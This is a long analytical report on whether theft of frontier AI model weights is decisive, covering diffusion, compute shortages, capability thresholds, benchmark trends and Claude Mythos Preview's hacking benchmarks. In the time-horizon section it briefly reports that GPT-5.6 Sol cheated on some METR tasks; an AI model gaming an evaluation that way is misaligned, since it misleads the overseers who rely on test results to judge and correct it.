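Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the general case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and that it will change the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change, which takes decades. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but diffusion, the spread of its use through society, is slower because companies have to build products on it and users have to learn what it is good for and rearrange their work. In August 2024, for example, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

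Proponents' main historical example is the electric factory. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. An owner who swapped the steam engine for one large electric motor saved little. The gains came once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained their workers.

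Kapoor and Narayanan's *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, applies this reasoning to short leads. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can outperform people at a wide range of tasks.) It rejects the claim that being a few months ahead would be critical, because competition between great powers depends on which of them uses AI better. It also distinguishes a model's capability, meaning how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capability, but the model has no power until the thief connects it to other systems and lets it act.

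For the claim about great powers, they rely on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding contrasts an "innovation sprint", which one country wins for good within a few years, with a "diffusion marathon", which lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line. He says the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but the United States spread it more widely. His RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, argues that American security officials are preparing for the sprint when they should be preparing for the marathon.

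Ding and Dafoe (2021) found in *Engines of Power* that electricity spread slowly through armies and navies too, even though armed forces can order people to use a new tool. Electricity changed war through searchlights, telegraphs, gun-firing systems and submarine motors, and the countries that gained most had strong electrical industries. Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in combat, in 1904, but its industry was too weak to exploit electricity fully. Only in 1930 did it generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe do not count the purchase of a single dynamo as successful adoption, and by that standard the theft of a single model would not count either. They contrast electricity with nuclear fission, which has few military uses and does not require a strong civilian nuclear industry.

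### How slow adoption changes the value of a delay

The earlier formula for exposure assumed that a thief could use the model on the day he stole it. Suppose instead that he needs some adoption time first, and would need just as long to put a model of his own to use. The exposure a theft adds becomes

max(0, min(catch-up time, preparation time − adoption time) − month of theft).

The slower thief from the earlier example needs eight months to catch up, while the defenders need five to prepare. By stealing the weights in month 1, he added four months of exposure. If he also needs three months of adoption time, he can attack only from month 4, and the theft adds one month. If he needs four months or more, the theft adds no exposure, so delaying it has no benefit.

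Slow adoption does not help in the same way against an advantage that defenders can never neutralise. It delays the thief's benefit, but he still gets it seven months sooner than he would have without the theft. Ding would presumably answer that seven months is a small head start in a process lasting twenty years, which is a fair point if the benefit is economic growth.

The more serious weakness in the diffusion argument is that adoption can begin before the theft. The forty years of electrification cover only the first reorganisation of factories. An owner who had already given each machine its own motor could fit a better motor the following year without rebuilding the factory. Similarly, a state whose hackers and scientists already work with AI every day could replace their current model with the stolen one, perhaps within days.

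How long a thief takes to adopt a stolen model depends on how much it already uses weaker ones, and observers disagree about how far along China is. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that China was well behind the United States in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, having put it into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If that is right, the diffusion argument makes theft by China more worrying, because China would need less time to adopt a stolen model. Neither assessment covers the intelligence services, which would probably be the first to use one.

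### The thief's chips

A shortage of chips is harder to get around. Many recent models do better if they work on a problem for longer before answering, which takes more computing with each use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that this could make stolen weights less valuable. He imagines that developers stop increasing the computing they use for training at about the level of GPT-4, and make further progress by using a hundred times as much computing on each task. Stealing the weights then saves the thief only the cost of training a model of GPT-4's size, which was falling by a factor of about four each year. The thief still has to pay for the computing on every task. If he used the model as widely as people use the leading ones, this would cost much more than training it.

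The claim that the weights would stop becoming more valuable depends on the plateau in training, which Ord inferred from press reports in late 2024. He allowed that training might only be slowing down. He also considered that developers might spend the extra computing during training, as DeepMind did with its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The program played against itself while searching many moves ahead, and DeepMind then trained the next version to predict the results of the search without searching. A thief who steals a model trained this way gets the benefit of that computing in the file. But he still needs chips to run the model, so that part of Ord's argument holds even if training has not plateaued.

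A thief with a tenth of the developer's computing capacity can run a tenth as many copies of the model at once, or the same number with a tenth of the computing each. In the second case, by Ord's rough rule of thumb, the copies would perform as if the model had been trained with only a fifth as much computing. The loss would be larger for tasks that reward long reasoning, such as mathematics and programming.

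How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose the developer can run 100,000 copies and the thief 10,000. A thorough search of one program for security flaws would take one copy 5,000 days, and a country depends on 2,000 such programs. The table shows how long the searches take if the copies can divide the work perfectly, first for an ordinary model and then for one that needs a hundred times as much computing per task. All the numbers are invented.

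| Job | Developer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Search one program | 72 minutes | 12 hours |
| Search all 2,000 programs | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| Search one program, heavy computing | 5 days | 50 days |
| Search all 2,000 programs, heavy computing | 27 years | 274 years |

A shortage of chips barely slows a thief who wants to break into one power station using the ordinary model. With the heavier model he needs fifty days, which may give the defenders time to act. But the heavier model's need for computing power also hinders the defenders, who have to protect all 2,000 programs and cannot search them all in any useful time. If the developer spreads its copies evenly, it has 50 on each program. The thief has only a tenth of the chips, but he can put all 10,000 of his copies on one program, 200 times as many as the developer has there.

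Some tasks require a thief to run many copies of the model, such as replacing workers across an economy or reading the messages of a whole population. AI research also needs many copies, along with more chips for the experiments themselves. Designing a single weapon or planning how to break into one network needs far fewer, so having only a tenth of the developer's computing capacity would slow a thief down but not stop them.

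One tenth is a plausible figure for a single Chinese company. Asia Times reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together on pace to invest about $650 billion in AI that year, while Alibaba had committed about $53 billion over three years. The average American company in that group was therefore investing roughly nine times as much per year as Alibaba. A Chinese intelligence service could probably use more chips than this comparison suggests, because it could take them from several companies at once and has no customers to serve. An American developer has to divide its chips among customers, research and training the next model.

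### From a better model to military domination

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that if China took the lead in AI, it would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thought this left out most of the argument. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions how a marginal lead in models becomes domination. He asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether a country can deploy it at scale, and whether it will last beyond the next model release.

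A drone force is a good test of his objection. Somebody has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move everything to the war. A better model might help with each step, but stealing the weights completes none of them, and building and fielding weapons takes time. Bauschard adds that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China by available estimates. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because definitions of a data centre vary and it does not measure computing power.

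The drones may not need a frontier model. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end data-centre chips. They also cite a Chinese-made dataset for training models to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Recognising a target depends on specialised data, so stealing a chatbot's weights would not necessarily give a thief that ability. But this evidence also makes Ord's argument less reassuring. If a small model on cheap hardware can guide a weapon, a shortage of data-centre chips will not stop a state from building it. A large stolen model might be useful once, to help design the small one.

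Bauschard would consider a Chinese lead a serious strategic advantage if China had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and the Americans could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover from them. Such a lead would matter because of what China could do to the United States, not because its models placed higher in a general ranking.

### Uses that need little adoption

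Such a gap is the best answer to the diffusion argument, because an attacker needs very few of the changes that make diffusion slow. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Such a flaw is valuable because so many other people have adopted the software that contains it. To use one, a state needs a small, existing team of professional hackers and the chips to run enough copies of the model for one search, but it does not have to retrain its workforce or reorganise its factories.

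Electrification had a similar effect. By the First World War, ships could hardly function without radio, and the British listened to German signals and broke the ciphers. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in that war. The codebreakers were few, but they were so useful because the German navy had adopted radio so widely.

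In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They point out that automated tools anyone could download have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and that defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But they also recall that when malicious software first spread by itself across networks, attackers briefly had the advantage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Supporters of delay are worried about a brief period of this kind.

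Their policy conclusion is still different. They think hostile states can match frontier abilities within months, so restrictions would delay them by a few months at most, and governments should concentrate on making hospitals, schools and power grids harder to damage. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. It is hard to see why they value extra months from a later release but not from a later theft.

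The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly leaves out military AI because that subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The essay also lists the theft of a model's weights among the shocks that a society should be able to withstand, so its argument does not imply that theft is harmless.

### What would change their minds

Recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next, is the only threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor clearly take seriously. They doubt it can speed up progress without limit, since experiments still need chips and some data has to come from the outside world, but they admit they could be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says their framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Even then, he doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone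 out of work.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes plans for regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is weak evidence about the value of a stolen model, because a model that cannot write a good paper alone may still make a laboratory's human researchers much faster. A better test of that value would be whether a laboratory's research speeds up when it gets a new model but no new chips. A speedup within weeks would be strong evidence against the view that holding the weights is seldom decisive.

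For cyberattacks, it would be strong evidence against this view if a small group with modest computing power used a new model to do lasting damage to a well-defended country before the defenders could respond. Many repairable intrusions would not be enough. Open-weight models already provide a partial test, since they are available to every state and have not made weak states strong. The test is only partial because defenders have the same models, whereas most defenders would never have been able to use a stolen frontier model.

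## Whether steady benchmark gains can produce sudden real-world effects

Steady improvement in one quantity can cause an abrupt change in another that depends on it. For example, a person learning to pick a five-pin lock can't open it until they can set all five pins. AI models could behave similarly. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, often measure the quantity that improves steadily, but a defender cares more about what a thief could do with a stolen copy, which could increase suddenly.

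### Long chains of steps

Suppose an attack on a network takes 20 steps, every step must succeed, and the model has the same chance of success at each. The chance that the whole attack works is the chance for one step raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability at each step | Whole attack succeeds | Whole attack succeeds, with one retry allowed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 95% |
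| 0.99 | 82% | 99.8% |

Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, a test of single steps would show what looks like a modest gain, but the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises almost sevenfold, from about 12 to 82 percent.

A model's chance of finishing a chain of steps rises quickly, but not instantly, as its error rate falls. Each time the error rate halves, the chance rises to roughly its own square root, for example from 10 percent to 32, then 56, then 75. This holds for chains of any length, though success on longer chains starts to climb later. If the error rate halves every four months, the climb from 10 to 75 percent takes a year.

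Real attacks differ from this calculation. Allowing one retry at each step helps a model with 90 percent reliability as much as raising its reliability to 99 percent would, but a failed step may alert the defenders and rule out a retry. An attacker with many targets can also use a less reliable model. A 12 percent chance against each of ten similar companies gives him about a 73 percent chance of breaking into at least one. The threshold is therefore sharpest for an attacker who gets only one try at a single well-guarded target, and much less sharp for a criminal who is willing to rob any of many companies.

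### Contests and prices

A small improvement can change who wins a race. Suppose a software maker needs ten days to repair a flaw after it becomes public, and attackers using the current model need fourteen days to build an exploit. The next model saves the attackers three days, but they still finish a day after the repair. The model after that saves them another three days, so their exploit works for two days before the repair.

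Chess is a real example of steady improvement in a contest. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) found no sudden jump in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Yet IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Under the usual rating formula, a player scores 36 percent when 100 points behind an opponent and 64 percent when 100 points ahead. In a match of 21 games without draws, that 200-point gain raises the chance of winning the match from about 9 percent to about 91 percent.

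The winner of a contest is less likely to change if both sides improve. A software maker with the new model might repair the flaw in seven days instead of ten, so an exploit that takes the attackers eight days to develop would again be too late. In a contest like this, a theft is dangerous mainly when the defenders don't yet have the model.

A steady fall in price can also produce a sudden effect. If a person does a job for $100 and a machine costs $400, nobody uses the machine. If the machine's cost halves every six months, it matches the person's after a year and is half as much six months later. Wages and standards vary across an economy, so employers would switch at different times. For a state that has stolen a model, price and chip shortages both matter mainly for work on a very large scale.

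### What spreads the effects out

People still have to do some of the work, which limits how much a better model speeds it up. If a model does half of a job instantly, the job goes twice as fast; at 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the speedup comes as the model's share nears 100 percent, so the remaining human work can delay a sudden effect for years without ruling it out.

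In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from a change of model, but hardly a sudden transformation of research.

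Slow adoption, discussed in the previous section, also spreads effects out. Across a whole economy, uneven capabilities do the same, because models become good enough for different jobs at different times. For a single attack, unevenness can make the change more sudden. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an attack has twenty steps and the model always fails one of them, getting better at the other nineteen won't make the attack succeed. Once the model learns the missing step, the attack may work almost immediately.

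An average score can hide a sudden gain in a particular ability. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score so that people can compare models released at different times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scores 61.2 on one such index, barely above the 60.9 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score on a test of scientific work at the command line rose from 22 to 65 percent, and its score on a test of turning printed string quartets into digital notation rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1.

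### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Typically, models do no better than random guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples of such abilities.

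In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness might be a mirage produced by the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the test gives a point only if all five digits are right. A model that gets 50 percent of digits right scores 3 percent, one that gets 80 percent right scores 33 percent, and one that gets 95 percent right scores 77 percent. The score seems to jump, but a test that gave credit for each digit would give the same models 50, 80 and 95 percent. The calculation is the same as for chained steps, with each digit as a step.

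Later research found that scoring does not explain every jump. Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. According to the passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls to a tipping point, and that a finer score "cannot eliminate" it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another kind of jump that remains under finer scoring. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may learn a skill while others don't. The average across copies then rises gradually, even though each copy that learns the skill does so abruptly.

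Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

For a defender, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one, even if it makes progress look abrupt, because an exploit with nineteen working parts out of twenty does not open the system. Smooth improvement on a score that gives partial credit is therefore no evidence that harm will increase gradually. Such a score can still give some warning, for example by showing that a model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time while few of its whole answers are correct.

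### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its researchers picked cases that seemed likely to contain one, collected data on each, and compared every advance with the earlier trend. They measured a jump by how many years ahead of that trend it came. For example, if a record stands at 600 and usually rises by two a year, reaching 800 should take 100 years. If it takes five, the new record is 95 years early.

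AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, caused by 63 events. Many of these jumps were in patchy data, where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and such jumps occurred in 32 percent of the trends. Since the researchers had looked for cases likely to jump, the rate for technology in general is probably lower. According to a comment on a follow-up study, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, AI Impacts had checked eight of the technologies on that study's list and found a jump in only three, although nearly all eight were plausible candidates for a big jump.

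Two of the ten events show how steady progress can cause a jump. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners in 1909, but planes could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. They got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing it. When a plane had the range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

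Missiles also made a sudden jump in 1957, when the first ballistic missile able to cross an ocean cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The jump was sudden because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must go extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump by calculating the speed a rocket needed.

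The evidence for sudden drops in cost is weaker. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Grace found more jumps in individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. Benchmarks of single skills may likewise jump more often than a model's overall usefulness. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, though two trends are very few to generalise from.

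### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50 percent.

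METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, though the figure depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Progress has since sped up. One forecaster, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, compared with about five hours for a model released only two and a half months earlier.

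*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate.

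The models did worse on the parts of the new tests that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models tried to design tests for METR's researchers to use, the researchers found none of them useful.

The trend is better established than the horizon of any one model. In METR's older set of 228 tasks, only five took a person 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considered neither figure reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by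 less than 10 percent under different assumptions. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not even represent the same improvement in the model. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to thirty than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between two and thirty minutes, a small gain in ability raises the horizon rapidly.

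### From 5 to 97.6 percent in fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how fast models can master a hard test. The best score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31 percent in January 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a score of 38 percent. By September, OpenAI's launch figures listed scores of 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

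Part of the rise came from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch staff corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another seven. If no model could have got credit for any of those 19, the earlier record of 38 percent amounted to about 60 percent of the other 31 problems. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the rise from 38 to 83 percent may overstate how much the models improved.

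If a test's problems are about equally difficult, steady improvement can take models from solving hardly any to solving nearly all of them in a short time. The next test may then start near zero again. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. All the problems are very hard, and each answer scores one or zero. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent.

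So the climb on Tier 4 does not show that mathematical ability itself jumped. It still made a great difference to anyone who needed problems of that difficulty solved, since a model from September 2026 nearly always solved them, while one from the summer of 2025 would nearly always have failed.

Sometimes a higher score comes from the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on a test of unfamiliar puzzles using the standard software, and 99.9 percent using software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. A thief who stole only the weights would have to build similar software to get the higher score.

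### What a smooth trend says about thresholds

A straight line on METR's chart does not support the steady-progress argument's assumption that each month's improvement is worth about the same to a thief. Suppose a decisive attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the model's risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. Suppose also that the model's horizon is now 40 hours and has been doubling every 3.6 months. It would finish the attack half the time today, but only 6 percent of the time seven months ago. Uneven abilities and human help would probably make the real change more gradual.

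The trend also does not show when a threshold will be crossed. If the horizon estimate is off by a factor of 2.3, the crossing date moves more than four months earlier or later, which is longer than many of the delays at issue.

A larger uncertainty is whether benchmarks reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those of OpenAI's and Google's models on the companies' own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also double every 3.6 months, they would take about a year and a half to grow 33-fold. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case catching up would take longer.

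We also cannot establish from steady benchmark gains that a decisive threshold exists. Someone who expects one has to explain which task matters, why partial success at it is nearly worthless, and why defenders with the same tools would not keep up. Engineers could calculate how fast a missile had to travel to cross an ocean, but no comparable formula exists for how reliable a model must be to disable a power grid.

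## Whether capability jumps cluster at model releases

Outsiders see most of a company's progress only when it releases a model, so steady progress looks like a series of jumps. Suppose a developer's best internal model gains one index point a month. If the company releases a model every two months, each scores 2 points more than the last. If it waits six months, the gap is 6 points and the launch looks like a leap, even though the internal rate of progress is the same.

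A capability gain counts as a step change only if it is larger than the trend predicts for the time since the previous model. At a pace of one point per month, a gain of 6 points is ordinary after six months, but after two months it is 4 points more than expected, which equals four extra months of progress.

Real jumps in capability would matter to a thief because he can only steal weights that already exist. If most progress came from a few big training runs, a theft just before one finished could yield a very different model from a theft just after. Delaying the theft by a month between runs would hardly change what he got.

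### How a capability index works

Comparing models from different years is awkward because few of them have taken the same tests, and old tests become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index that appears most often in this debate, gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the known results at once. In its simplest form,

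expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.2 (both invented), a model with an ability of 140 should score 12 percent. Models at 150, 160 and 170 should score 50, 88 and 98 percent. The last ten points of ability add only ten percentage points to the score, so a nearly exhausted test is bad at telling a strong model from a very strong one.

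The scale has no natural zero, so a score is informative only in comparison with other scores. Globaia explains that Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds new models and benchmarks, which can change old scores by a few points.

Epoch AI calculates that the best score rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since, so a one-point gain now takes a little under a month. The change came with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It was a lasting increase in the rate of progress rather than a one-time jump in scores. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in other measures of capability, though it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

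Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record. The table compares five of the twelve gains from one record to the next with the gains expected at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Days since the previous record | Gain in points | Gain expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
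| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

OpenAI's o1 made the largest gain, but three months of ordinary progress would have produced more than half of it. All thirteen models were within about 2.2 points of the trend line, or less than two months of progress. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so it was bound to pass fairly close to them. Even so, the public record up to June 2026 shows smoother progress than the excitement around individual launches suggests.

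### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a real jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic scored it on its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the technical document Anthropic published with the model, says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few results connect this version to Epoch's public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

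Up to February 2026, the scores of Anthropic's best models had followed a trend line rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead. The exact size of the lead is uncertain, partly because most of the benchmarks had become too easy for the model.

Anthropic also tried to measure whether progress had sped up. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Splitting the scores at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gave a ratio of 1.86, and splitting them at Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gave 4.28.

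The two figures differ so much because a single jump looks steeper over a shorter period. If progress runs at 14 points a year and one model then adds an extra 5.8 points, the slope is about 3.5 times the old one when measured over the last two months, about twice over the last four and a half months, and 1.4 times over a full year. None of these ratios shows that the next model will also come early.

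Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. The two models were thus four months of progress apart. The most likely reason is size. *Claude Mythos #3* points out that Mythos is larger than the Opus models and argues that its score is unsurprising once size is taken into account. Anthropic could again make good use of a larger model, and the post treats that change as a break in its own right.

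Anthropic attributed the gain to advances by its human researchers and said that earlier AI models had not helped them significantly. It withheld the details as too sensitive. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview's score is not evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

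Most of the jump disappears when the comparison includes other companies. On Epoch's public index, three earlier Anthropic models were below the trend for all companies when they came out: Opus 4.1 by 5.5 points, Opus 4.5 by 4.3 and Opus 4.6 by 2.2. *How good is Mythos?*, a statistical analysis from May 2026, estimated Mythos Preview's score on the index at between 160.4 and 161.5, depending on which benchmarks it included, which is one to two months ahead of the trend. More than half of the improvement over Opus 4.6, relative to the field, was therefore Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

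*Claude Mythos #3* still favors comparing Claude models with each other, because the index probably underrates all of them for the same reasons. For theft, the better comparison depends on the thief. A state that can break into any leading company cares about the best model from any of them, and for that state Mythos Preview came slightly early. A state whose only spy works at Anthropic would have gained five months' worth of ordinary progress by waiting for Mythos Preview.

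The models' dates are also inconsistent. *How good is Mythos?* dated the other models from their public release, but had to date Mythos Preview from its announcement. If the public had got access a month or two later, the model would have been on the trend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 when the trend stood at 162.0. A customer who bought access to each new model as it came out would therefore have seen no unusual jump in capability.

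To measure what a thief could have taken, a fair comparison would date every model from the end of its training instead.

### The same model on hacking tests

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview mainly concerned hacking, and a general index might not show a jump in one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber index. Most of them test whether a model can build an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, scored about three months ahead.

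*How good is Mythos?* had pooled fewer cyber tests a month earlier and found hardly any jump.

| Skills tested | Source of the estimate | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | *How good is Mythos?* | 1 to 2 months | −1 to 4.5 months |
| Cyber | *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 months | up to 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |
| Cyber | Epoch AI | 7 months | 3 to 13 months (90 percent interval) |

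The two cyber estimates disagree partly because they describe different versions of the model. Outside testers first received an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities were very close to those of GPT-5.5. The checkpoint that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger, but its results came too late for the May analysis.

The choice of tests mattered too. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as the best evidence against a large jump. This test has 1,507 old software flaws, and for each one a model has to write code that causes a crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, both about where the trend predicted. Epoch thinks scores on this test have little room left to rise, because some of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from and models can crash almost every program when they are allowed to use any flaw. Mythos Preview was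 well ahead on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where scores could still rise.

Epoch's estimate is the better guide to exploit building because it uses the right checkpoint and harder tests. But its interval of 3 to 13 months is very wide, and the result does not extend to hacking as a whole. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a leap in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and companies had begun to spend far more on looking for them.

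Some of the apparent suddenness came from models reaching the top scores on older tests. *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander pointing out that scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench had risen from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. Anyone following that benchmark would have expected a very capable hacking model around this time. *Claude Mythos #3* agrees that such a model would come soon, but suggests its timing surprised even people at Anthropic.

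### The British measurements

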